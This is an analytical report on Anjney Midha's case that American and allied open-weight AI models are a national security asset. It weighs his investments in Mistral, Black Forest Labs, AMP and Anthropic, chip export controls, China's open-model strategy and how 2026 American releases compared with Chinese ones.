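# Anjney Midha's case for open AI models as a national security asset

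## Who is Anjney Midha, and what has he invested in?

Anjney Midha is a technology investor who argues that the United States and its allies lose security and influence if the best AI models that anyone can download are Chinese. He wants American and allied companies to release downloadable models good enough for the rest of the world to prefer. He made this case as a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, where he led investments in two European developers of such models, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs. He has since founded AMP, which supplies AI developers with computing power.

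### Open and closed models

Today's AI models are mostly very long lists of numbers. A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and then predicts the text that should come next. Training, which is the expensive part, adjusts billions of multipliers, called weights, a little at a time until the predictions improve. The finished weights fit into a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough suitable chips can run the model to get answers, which engineers call inference. They can also change the model by training it further on a particular language, task or set of values. This post-training usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

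The developer of a closed model keeps the model's files private. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, and the developer can monitor the requests, refuse some of them, change the model or cut a customer off. Anthropic's Claude models work this way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files, and after that it cannot see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. This lack of control may appeal to a government that fears dependence on a foreign supplier, but it is also why critics worry about misuse.

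"Open-source AI" is strictly a narrower term. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish weights but not that much detail about their data, so their downloadable models are open-weight, although Midha, a16z and much of the press call them open source.

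A model can be downloadable and come with restrictions. Some licences allow research but forbid commercial use, and others list forbidden purposes. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, is more permissive and lets people use, modify and sell what they download with few conditions. Because these limits are legal rather than technical, a bank with a compliance department will respect a ban on commercial use, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service that has the files can ignore it.

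### From Ubiquity6 to AMP

Midha comes from India and Singapore and studied at Stanford University. He left graduate work in bioinformatics there to join Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm, and later co-founded and ran Ubiquity6, a computer vision and augmented reality company that the chat service Discord bought in 2021. At Discord he managed the products for outside developers and launched the partnership with Midjourney, an image generator that people used by typing in Discord chats. On 25 July 2023, Casado (2023) announced in *Anjney Midha* that Midha would join a16z as a general partner, one of the people who choose the firm's investments. Axios reported the hiring the same day in *Andreessen Horowitz doubles down on AI with new general partner* (2023).

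Much of Midha's work at a16z was finding chips for start-ups. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors running together, and start-ups had trouble renting that many. Midha set up a programme called Oxygen, through which a16z rented and bought Nvidia processors and offered them to start-ups, along with cash, in exchange for shares. *Andreessen Horowitz’s Midha on Its Compute Cluster* (Mascarenhas, 2025) is a September 2025 interview with him about the programme for The Information, a technology news site. By then the programme had grown from one cluster of chips to several, and Midha said he was working on a way to make it ten times larger.

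AMP followed five weeks later. Undated biographies disagree about when Midha left a16z, and some still list him there. The Information reported that on Friday 24 October 2025 he told a16z's staff he was setting up an outside venture to "provide compute and capital to frontier AI teams". (A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.) A later article in The Information calls him a former general partner. But *Anjney Midha*, a16z's profile of him, still listed him in June 2026 as a venture partner, a title that venture firms generally give to people outside the full partnership, and as a director of seven companies on the firm's behalf. So he gave up the general partner post but kept a looser tie to a16z, which also invested in AMP. In October 2026, *The Spinodal Moment* (Murawczyk, 2026) introduced him as AMP's founder and a former general partner.

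AMP buys computing capacity from companies that own data centres, and owns none itself. It shares this capacity among start-ups, universities and other groups that could not get the same terms alone. Midha compares the arrangement to an electricity grid, according to The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Members contribute money, or sometimes training data or models, and AMP bargains for all of them at once. AMP also has a venture arm that invests in AI start-ups. According to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*, companies in its portfolio get computing power at cost, and AMP resells the rest at a modest profit.

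AMP's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026) reports that private investors have committed $1.3 billion to the project. The Information had reported that Midha was trying to raise more than $10 billion. AMP expects 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2026 and aims for 1.9 gigawatts over five years. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. AMP is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose, in this case a healthy "independent" frontier technology industry. Mistral and Black Forest Labs are founding members of the grid.

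### Mistral

Three former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded the French company Mistral in 2023. That December, a16z led a €385 million investment round that valued Mistral at €2 billion, including the new money, according to *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023), a notice from Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised a16z. Mascarenhas puts the round at $415 million and a16z's contribution at $200 million.

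a16z credits its announcement of the investment to Midha and two colleagues. Their case rests on a comparison with software. Most of the systems under modern computing, such as the Linux operating system and the Postgres database, are open source, and the announcement attributes their success to outside contributors who find faults and add features that no single engineering team would have managed. On this view communities build software that is cheaper, faster and safer, and AI will go the same way. Mistral had already drawn a community of developers who tested its models, made them run more efficiently and adapted them to new tasks.

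The announcement mentions neither national security nor China, and it uses the word "security" only to mean software with fewer flaws. It also lists "less restrictive filtering" as an attraction of Mistral's models, which a reader worried about misuse would consider a drawback.

The comparison with Linux is also weaker than it seems. A programmer can contribute a fix to Linux that benefits everyone who installs the next version, whereas a developer who adapts a Mistral model produces a separate variant and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to the announcement, most of these developers do not train new models from scratch. They depend on Mistral, or another well-funded company, to keep paying for new base models and giving them away.

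Mistral has not always given its models away. The table shows the terms of some of its main releases and of the first family of models from Black Forest Labs.

| Model | Date | Weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Public | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Public | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Private | Through a paid service |
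| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Public | Only with a separate licence |
| Mistral Small 3 | January 2025 | Public | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Private | Through a paid service |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Public | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | August 2024 | Public | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | Public | Only with a separate licence |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | Private | Through a paid service |

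From February 2024 until December 2025, a business could not simply download Mistral's strongest model and put it to work, though it could do so with smaller ones. The company earned money from its best model and used the free ones to win developers, a reasonable strategy for a business that has to pay for its own training. In December 2025, Mistral published the weights of its new flagship, Large 3, under Apache 2.0. Later flagships may not be open, however. Anyone who counts on Mistral as a lasting source of open models for the West is relying on a commercial decision that the company has already changed.

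### Black Forest Labs

Black Forest Labs makes image-generation models. Its founders, Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and Andreas Blattmann, had created Stable Diffusion, the open-weight image model that most hobbyists and many companies were then building on. *Investing in Black Forest Labs* (Midha, Mascorro and colleagues, 2024) announced a16z's seed investment, the first money a start-up usually takes from professional investors, on 1 August 2024. It noted that nine of the ten most downloaded image generators on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, derived from Stable Diffusion. Midha later told Mascarenhas that a16z had put about $120 million into the company over its first two rounds, and that it was the only new start-up in which he led an investment in 2024.

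The reasons resemble those for Mistral. Open weights would let more people find uses for the models and improve them, and let outside researchers look for biases and faults. This announcement also contains no security argument, and it omits that open weights let users remove a model's safeguards against, for example, sexual images of real people.

Midha and colleagues also wrote that the company would release "core models with permissive licenses". FLUX.1 came out the same day, and only one of its three versions fit that description. The company tuned that version, [schnell], for speed and let anyone use it commercially. The [dev] version produced better pictures, but businesses needed a separate agreement to use it. The best version, [pro], was closed. Black Forest Labs took the same approach with FLUX.2 in November 2025, selling access to the strongest version and publishing a somewhat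 weaker one under a non-commercial licence.

Black Forest Labs raised another $300 million in December 2025. Its *Laying the Foundations for Visual Intelligence* (2025) gives a valuation of $3.25 billion, including the new money, and names Salesforce Ventures and "Anjney Midha (AMP)" as leaders of the round. AMP's fact sheet dates the corporation's founding to January 2026, so Midha was evidently doing deals under the AMP name before then. a16z also invested again, so Midha is connected to Black Forest Labs through both firms.

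Mistral is French, and Black Forest Labs, usually described as German, has headquarters in Freiburg and San Francisco. Midha's case therefore has to cover the United States and its allies together, which raises a difficulty that a purely American case would not. Mistral appeals to European buyers partly because it makes them less dependent on American technology companies. The Star describes Mistral's agreement with Nvidia to pool computing power for European companies and nations as a way to reduce that dependence, and Midha discussed Europe's wish to escape American dominance on the podcast 20VC in April 2026. People in the industry call this sovereign AI, a term with no agreed definition that roughly means a country's or company's control over the models and computers it depends on. A French model that displaces a Chinese one in Warsaw or Nairobi fits Midha's argument well, but if it displaces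 an American one, whether the United States gains anything depends on how much one values the alliance.

### Interests on both sides

Midha stands to gain if governments and companies accept his argument. He is a director of Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and both would benefit from public contracts for Western open models or light rules on releasing weights. F4 Fund, a weaker source than the companies' own statements, also lists AMP as co-leader of a $1.1 billion investment in River AI. River AI develops open AI systems and was founded by Igor Babuschkin, who earlier co-founded Elon Musk's xAI.

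But he also owns part of Anthropic, one of the largest closed-model companies. He told Mascarenhas that he advised its founders every week in 2021 and put his "life savings" into the company as one of its first investors. The title of 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) refers to a much larger, later investment. Anthropic (2026) confirms the investment but not the amount. Its announcement of 12 February lists AMP among the significant investors in a $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic named AMP again when it announced its next round in May. If the whole $300 million went into the February round, it bought less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic. But the sum is nearly a quarter of the capital that AMP says investors have committed.

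These companies' interests conflict on some questions and align on others. Strict limits on publishing weights would hurt Mistral and might well help Anthropic, which would face fewer free competitors. Midha seems to have invested with both outcomes in mind. He told Mascarenhas that the market would support perhaps "three in closed source, and maybe one or two in open-source". His investments are much less hedged on China, because measures against Chinese models would tend to help Western developers whether their models are open or closed. The exception is OpenRouter, where he is also a director. It gives customers access to hundreds of models through a single connection and takes a fee on what they spend, including on Chinese models. AMP benefits when more independent laboratories train more models of any kind.

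Midha's interests do not make his argument wrong. They can explain why he speaks up and which figures he picks or leaves out, but they do not determine whether a figure, such as the number of downloads of a Chinese model, is correct. As a director, he also sees orders and budgets that the public does not, which gives him knowledge most commentators lack. Outsiders cannot check that knowledge, though, and a16z warns in the standard notice under its posts that it has not independently verified information from the companies it invests in.

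Two of Midha's claims in the September 2025 interview show why his figures are worth checking. He said that he gets 20% to 25% of the companies he backs. At the published valuation, all the investors in Mistral's 2023 round together got about 19% of the company, and a16z supplied roughly half the money. Unless chips or later purchases added a good deal to a16z's stake, it was well below his range. He also answered sceptics of model companies by saying that Anthropic had gone from $1 billion to $5 billion in "run rate" in eight months and Mistral from zero to $1.6 billion in total contract value in a year. Run rate is current revenue scaled up to twelve months. Total contract value is everything customers have agreed to pay over their contracts, which can last several years. Both numbers may be accurate, but total contract value is much easier to make large, so the comparison makes Mistral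 look closer to Anthropic than its yearly revenue would.

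## Why does he say open models serve American security?

When Midha announced a16z's investments in Mistral and Black Forest Labs, he argued that open models make better software. He made his national security argument in podcasts in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of value in American stock market history. In March, Midha discussed AI as "cultural infrastructure" and a matter of national security with Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral (Huang, Mensch and Midha, 2025, *Winning the Global AI Race*). In May, in *Sovereign AI*, Midha, Appenzeller and Torenberg (2025) discussed whether the world needs a "Marshall Plan for AI". Midha gave the fullest version of his case in June, when Nathan Labenz interviewed him on The Cognitive Revolution, in an episode also titled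 *Sovereign AI*. a16z had recently bought the network that produces the podcast, but Labenz still disputed several of Midha's points.

### The argument in steps

Midha moved between topics in the interview. Put in order, his argument runs like this:

1. AI models carry values, which they pick up from their training data and post-training. Citizens will talk to them every day, and hospitals, banks and armed forces will run on them.
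2. Governments therefore want control over the models their countries rely on.
3. A closed foreign model does not give them that control, because the company that runs it, or that company's government, can switch it off.
4. Few countries can train a leading model from scratch. Most of those that want control will take an open-weight model and adapt it.
5. They will choose the best one they can get. If it is Chinese, they will build on Chinese technology and come to depend on China.
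6. Early choices of infrastructure last for decades, so the United States should offer its allies a better option now.

Midha uses "sovereign AI" to mean the control in the second step, though people want it for different reasons. A technology chief at a European company wants to know which governments can demand the company's data, while a prime minister worries more about whose values the models reflect. Midha does not think a country needs to control everything. He said it could live with losing a foreign entertainment service, but probably not the systems behind its defence or health care.

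He also mentioned the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets the authorities demand data from American cloud companies even if the data is stored abroad. He overstated the law's reach when he asked whether customers would accept the US government having "total access" to their work, since the authorities need a warrant or another legal order. But a European company may still reasonably prefer a supplier outside American jurisdiction.

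The fifth step is the weakest, because an open model's Chinese origin matters less if a government can retrain the model to reflect its own values. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues report in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a 2025 Stanford University study, that researchers have removed the censorship from Chinese models fairly easily. The Chinese government also cannot switch off a copy running on a computer in Brasília.

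*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) gives the best answer to this objection. A country that has downloaded a model can keep it forever, but in a year or two it will want a better one, and by then its engineers, software and adapted versions may all be suited to one Chinese family of models. China's influence would come from being the supplier everyone has to return to. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks this dependence is still shallow, because a ministry that can switch to an American model next quarter is not tied to a Chinese supplier.

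Midha also defended openness by arguing that American laboratories cannot stop China from stealing their model weights, so a country should not rely on keeping them secret for its security. This is a good reason to doubt secrecy as a defence against China, but a poor reason to publish the weights, because publishing would give the model to everybody rather than to one government.

### What Brazil would do

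Labenz used Brazil to test the idea. Suppose the government there wants an assistant for public clinics. It would download the weights of an open base model, such as Mistral's Large 3, to a data centre in Brazil. Next it would train the model further on Brazilian Portuguese text, clinical guidelines and examples of good answers. Brazilian doctors and patients would then say which of two answers they preferred, and engineers would use those judgements to adjust the weights again. After testing, the clinics could run the model without sending patient records abroad. When a better base model came out, the team would repeat most of this work.

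Midha thinks local knowledge matters most in the stage where people judge a model's answers. A computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is right, but only a Brazilian can judge whether advice to a worried parent in Recife sounds natural. Access to the weights also lets engineers change much more of the model than a closed provider would allow.

Labenz suggested a simpler plan, in which Brazil would collect the same material and give it to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would gladly train on it. He was fairly confident that a Brazilian national champion would do worse than these companies for at least two to five years, even at serving Brazilians. Midha agreed that Brazil should not try to train its own base model in the short term. But he said ChatGPT spoke Hindi, his native language, like an American tourist, and that people would want to talk to a local.

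This is one man's impression of a mid-2025 product, and the obvious remedy, as Labenz argued, is more Hindi training data. Labenz probably had the stronger argument on quality. But his plan cannot give Brazil a model that keeps running after a dispute with Washington, so Midha's case for local post-training depends on how likely a government thinks such a dispute is. Labenz also pointed out that Brazil could do both.

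Midha expects countries that start with post-training to learn the rest over 10 to 20 years. His example is Suzuki, which set up a joint venture in India and trained local workers, who later came to run much of the industry. Labenz replied that every car has to be built, whereas a trained model costs almost nothing to copy. A country may therefore never get the repeated practice that taught Indian workers to make cars.

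### A Marshall Plan for AI

The original Marshall Plan provided American aid to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and tied the recipients more closely to the United States. In Midha's version, allies would own and adapt open models and run them on American chips. He believes wealthy countries insist on independence in models but are "totally happy" to buy their chips from America.

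His main example was Mistral Compute, which Mistral and Nvidia had announced that month. Nvidia supplies the chips for a large European data centre, where customers can run Mistral's models or other open ones. Midha, who is a director of Mistral, called its choice of American chips a huge win for America because it could have chosen those of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company. But later in the interview he accepted that it might take three to five years to build a frontier data centre with Huawei's Ascend chips. If so, Mistral had no real Chinese alternative in 2025, and the win was smaller than he suggested.

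The comparison with the Marshall Plan is loose. The United States gave away most of the Marshall Plan money, whereas in Midha's examples the allies pay. He also named no budget for his plan and no agency to run it. He described the Gulf states' deals with the Trump administration as an extension of the same idea, and said they require those states to match every investment in data centres at home with one in the United States. These are export deals with a diplomatic benefit, and they may still be good policy, but they offer little to a country that cannot afford the chips.

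An ally that worries about losing access to an American model should also worry about American chips. Installed chips normally keep working, so the danger is less immediate, but Washington can refuse to sell the next generation. Sharma notes that Washington capped the computing power available to developing countries in January 2025 and dropped the rule by May. Labenz also brought up an unverified rumour that some of the Gulf deals included a remote off switch, and Midha did not address it in his reply. Midha's plan would leave allies in control of the model but dependent on America for the hardware. This arrangement gives America influence, which is why the plan serves American security, but it might also make a cautious ally hesitate.

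### Do early choices last thirty years?

When Labenz said that China was still a few years from exporting AI infrastructure, Midha agreed but argued that the next three to five years would determine the following thirty. A country that builds its first data centre with Huawei chips will probably use them for the second and third. He gave no data to support the thirty-year claim, and the cost of switching varies widely between models, chips and buildings.

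Models are the easiest to replace. A team has to repeat its post-training, rewrite some software and test everything again, which is tedious but takes months at most for many uses. According to Sharma, developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately used both American and Chinese base models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, also concludes that Chinese suppliers have not yet locked their users in. It found that about 40 per cent of new language model variants on Hugging Face came from Alibaba's Qwen family, though that figure does not show how hard it would be for a company to stop using Qwen.

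Chips are harder to replace because engineers write software for a particular make and learn its quirks, but chips also wear out or become outdated. Midha said that graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, account for 60 to 70 per cent of a modern data centre, and large cloud companies typically write such equipment off over about five or six years. A country would therefore have to pay this largest part of the cost again about five times in thirty years, and could consider another supplier each time. The building and its power supply last much longer, but they do not commit the owner to Huawei or Nvidia.

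Telecoms offer better evidence for Midha's case. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, then had to add another $3 billion as approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. Sharma reports that the work is still unfinished after six years. Ethiopia built its national network with $1.5 billion of Chinese credit from 2006, and later had to split a contract between two Chinese suppliers to regain some bargaining power. AI hardware should be easier to replace because it sits in far fewer places than phone masts do, but these cases show that a cheap first offer can become expensive.

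So the thirty-year claim is exaggerated, and what truth it has applies mostly to hardware. It supports selling American chips abroad more directly than it supports releasing American models. To connect the two, Midha needs to show that adopting Chinese models leads countries to buy Chinese chips. There are early signs of this. DeepSeek said in August 2025 that it had designed a new data format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day of its release in spring 2026. Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system in 2025 that combined DeepSeek with Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. But Sharma also says that engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days, and as long as that is true, a country can use Qwen and still buy from Nvidia.

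### Why China's companies give models away

Midha told Labenz that the Chinese Communist Party sees leading open models as a "core national capability" and will keep releasing them for as long as they bring China soft power (influence through attraction rather than force). He said cloud revenue had nothing to do with the releases. He described DeepSeek as working with the party's approval and Alibaba as the business that sells DeepSeek's models to companies.

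Midha was wrong about the revenue. Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, develops Qwen, a direct rival to DeepSeek's models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models benefit the company by increasing demand for computing, and Kotasthane and colleagues report that its cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Tsai recalled that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Alibaba's engineers cancelled their holidays and slept at the office until they had a competitive model, which suggests that Alibaba saw DeepSeek as a competitor rather than a sales partner.

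Other companies had commercial reasons too. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, said in March 2024 that it would probably be irrational for a company with a leading model to publish it, and that laggards were more likely to publish theirs. Moonshot was behind then and later published its own models. Baidu had long defended closed models, but it released the weights of some of its flagship models in June 2025, after rivals had won users with open models. Some researchers also want recognition from their peers abroad.

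The Chinese state matters, but it seems to have followed the companies. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that senior politicians took notice only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. Beijing had promoted open-source technology since at least 2017, mostly by creating favourable conditions for it. Kotasthane and colleagues think the government saw the diplomatic value of open models after DeepSeek's success and then encouraged more of them. By July 2026, President Xi Jinping was announcing a 29-country AI cooperation organisation and 5,000 training places for developing countries. Midha described this official attitude well, but he mistakenly treated it as the reason companies first released the models.

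These motives help predict when the releases might stop. If soft power were the only motive, Beijing would have little reason to restrict the models while foreigners kept adopting them. Kotasthane and colleagues expected restrictions to start around late 2028, once a few large companies dominated the market and foreign customers found it hard to leave.

A test came sooner than that, on 16 October 2026, when China's commerce and science ministries published draft export rules covering 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to transfer a large model's core technology abroad if the model met any of several conditions. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* lists three: more than 10^26 calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The rules would ban the export of models trained on what China classes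 as "core data".

The draft is lenient towards open releases. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote the commerce ministry as saying that companies would get automatic licences for open releases almost as soon as they applied. The rules would not cover technology that is already public, and members of the new cooperation organisation would get additional help. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that the published versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt even though both exceed the 2-trillion-parameter limit. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit but would not be exempt because it is closed.

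This supports Midha's view that Beijing values open models as a diplomatic tool, since it chose to protect open models while reconsidering its controls. The draft also suits Chinese companies, because it leaves paid online access to their models unrestricted and so lets them keep earning money abroad. Yuyuan Tantian, which *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) describes as an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered under the interim rules and completed open releases. But if Beijing adopts the draft, even automatic licensing will give officials a point at which they can delay or refuse the next release, and Sharma's worry about dependence on future models will be harder to dismiss.

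### Chip controls and Huawei

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Midha thinks this was a mistake. He argued that without the controls, China's chip industry might have stayed dependent on America for another twenty years. Instead, Chinese companies invested heavily in Huawei, which had not even been "in the game" for leading chips. He would prefer that America sell the best technology to everybody, "including the Chinese".

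The controls did give Beijing a stronger reason to replace American chips. MERICS (2025), a German research institute that studies China, describes home-grown technology as a top priority there, especially in the face of the controls. But China had that ambition before the 2022 rules. Kotasthane and colleagues put its state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 at more than $150 billion, and Huawei introduced its first Ascend AI processors before 2022. Midha may be right that the controls sped up that effort, but he gave no evidence that China would otherwise have accepted twenty more years of dependence.

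Labenz doubted that China had chips to export. DeepSeek had said publicly that it could not get enough processors, and Chinese companies would presumably buy everything Huawei could make. Midha answered that one should look at where Huawei was heading over five years. That is a fair point, but the shortage also weakens his case, because Chinese companies will compete with foreign buyers for Huawei's chips as long as the controls keep them short of Nvidia's.

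The case for the controls is that training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so a country that cannot buy enough of them will fall behind. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies have found ways around them. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused one Chinese company, Moonshot, of acquiring servers with advanced Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand. If he is right, the controls have gaps, but Chinese developers also still want American chips enough to look for those gaps.

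Midha's own estimate supports the case for chip export controls. He thought Huawei might need three to five years to match American chips for training, so the controls could hold China back until sometime between 2028 and 2030. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by then will think the delay is worth a stronger Huawei later. Midha disagrees because he thinks about infrastructure in decades. But he also worries that the best open models will be Chinese, and unrestricted sales of Nvidia chips would help Chinese companies train them.

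In June 2025 he said it would not be "that crazy" for China to do without American chips for inference within two to three years, that is, by mid-2027 to mid-2028. By December 2026 the forecast was not yet due, and the evidence was mixed. Eight Chinese chipmakers could run DeepSeek's new model from the day of its release, so compatibility is no longer a serious obstacle. But Kotasthane and colleagues put Huawei's Ascend chips at about 60 per cent of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. A company can make up for slower chips by using more of them, if it can get them and pay for the electricity.

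Making enough chips is the harder part. The same authors say that serving a popular model can take ten to a hundred times as many chips as training it, and rumours suggest that only about 30 per cent of the most advanced chips from SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, are usable. The authors still argue that China has spare inference capacity, but the chips they mention include Nvidia's H800 and A100, which help China serve its users but leave it dependent on American chips. Midha is probably right that Chinese chips can run good models, but it is much less certain that China can make enough of them to stop using American ones by mid-2028.

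### Others who reached the same conclusion

Others also wanted America to lead in open models. Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, called open-source AI a national security imperative in early 2025. Jared Dunnmon, a former technical director for AI at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, argued in Foreign Affairs that February that the United States needed to lead the open-source race. In its policy papers, a16z concentrates on domestic law and wants the government to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models. Sharma wants America to offer open models together with affordable computing power and finance, a proposal close to Midha's Marshall Plan but with the funding that his plan lacks.

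The White House adopted part of Midha's programme in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan treats open-weight models as a strategic asset but also calls for stronger export controls, so one can accept Midha's case for open models without accepting his case against the controls. Midha's argument is distinctive because it starts with what foreign governments want to buy. He is content for them to use a French model if it runs on American chips.

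## Is China ahead in open models, and did the American recovery he forecast arrive?

In late October 2025, Midha told the Fortune Global Forum in Riyadh that powerful open models were "really China's game right now", apart from Mistral's and a few small, specialised American ones. He expected the West to recover. *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as forecasting "a wave of open-weight models from American labs" in three to five months, or between late January and late March 2026.

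"China's game" could mean that Chinese companies make the most capable open models, that people use Chinese models more than any others, or that this use gives China influence abroad. Midha's security argument depends on influence, but most of the evidence is about capability and use.

### The American releases

Midha described the position in October 2025 fairly accurately. The strongest American open-weight model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released in August as a cheaper alternative to its closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single score, gives it 141 points, against 146 for a Qwen model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier. For scale, about 8 points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. Midha was generous to make an exception for Mistral, because businesses could not yet freely use its best models.

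American developers did publish open models over the next five months. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November, with up to 32 billion parameters. Nvidia released the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano in December and the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super in March. In January the start-up Arcee released Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and, like Olmo 3, an Apache 2.0 licence. Google released Gemma 4 a few days after Midha's deadline.

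He had said only that people would "start to see" a wave, so on a generous reading these models count. But none of them took the lead from China. Between November and February, the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released five open models that Epoch AI scores between 145 and 148.

The stronger American models came later in 2026. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, was the highest-scoring American open model at its release, though *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* places it below the top tier. Thinking Machines, a San Francisco start-up, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July and Inkling 2 Small on 5 November. Reflection AI, a New York company, released Beam on 5 October. On 1 December Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super and Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight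 Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives Ergo's size as 1.1 trillion parameters. A wave of American releases did come, but most of it arrived four to eight months after Midha's deadline.

These models come on different terms. Nvidia published the training data and methods for Nemotron 3 Ultra as well as the weights, which brings it close to open source in the strict sense. Florian Brand told Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, that Amazon's own licence for Ergo forbids certain uses and requires some users to share revenue with Amazon, an increasingly common condition. Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, wondered whether such licences earn enough for companies to keep releasing models; if they do not, the American recovery could be short.

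### Did they catch up with China?

Chinese developers also kept improving their models. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. That headline was an overstatement, since Moonshot's own broader tests generally put K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. In October Moonshot followed K3 with the 3-trillion-parameter K3.1 Pro. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that the new model was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

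Amazon (2026) tested Ergo against these rivals. The table shows the percentage of tasks each open model completed on the first try in two public programming tests and a private one that Amazon drew from its own engineering work.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Amazon's private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 77.9 | 63.3 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 74.2 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
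| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 69.5 | 36.9 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 67.3 | 12.9 | 51.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 59.1 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 56.6 | 5.1 | 28.1 |
| Beam | Reflection AI, US | 42.0 | 4.5 | 26.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 3.7 | 0.0 | 4.1 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests that Amazon reported, but Ergo won on all three of Amazon's private measures. Amazon wrote the private tests itself, which is a reason for caution, but the answers to private tests cannot have leaked into a model's training data. Ergo also has little more than a third of Kimi's parameters, and it finished the private programming tasks in two-thirds of the time Kimi took, at about 10 per cent lower cost.

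The other American models did worse. Beam matched GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June, in Reflection's own tests, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026). By the time Beam came out, Z.ai had replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, converts the scores into time by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models by this measure, and Ergo was 177 days behind. The wave had narrowed the gap, but America's best open model was still about three months behind China's.

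### How much credit does the AI Action Plan deserve?

In Riyadh, Midha credited the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 with the recovery he forecast. The plan says that open models could become global standards in some fields, but it leaves developers to decide whether to release their weights. It recommends that the government make it easier for start-ups and academics to get large amounts of computing power, and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The plan itself provided no money to train an American flagship model.

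Midha thought the White House plan would free researchers from "navigating 50 different pieces of legislation", one for each state, but that relief had not arrived when his forecast fell due. The White House could not repeal state laws through a plan. It could only threaten to send federal money elsewhere. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a version of the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill that Midha had campaigned against.

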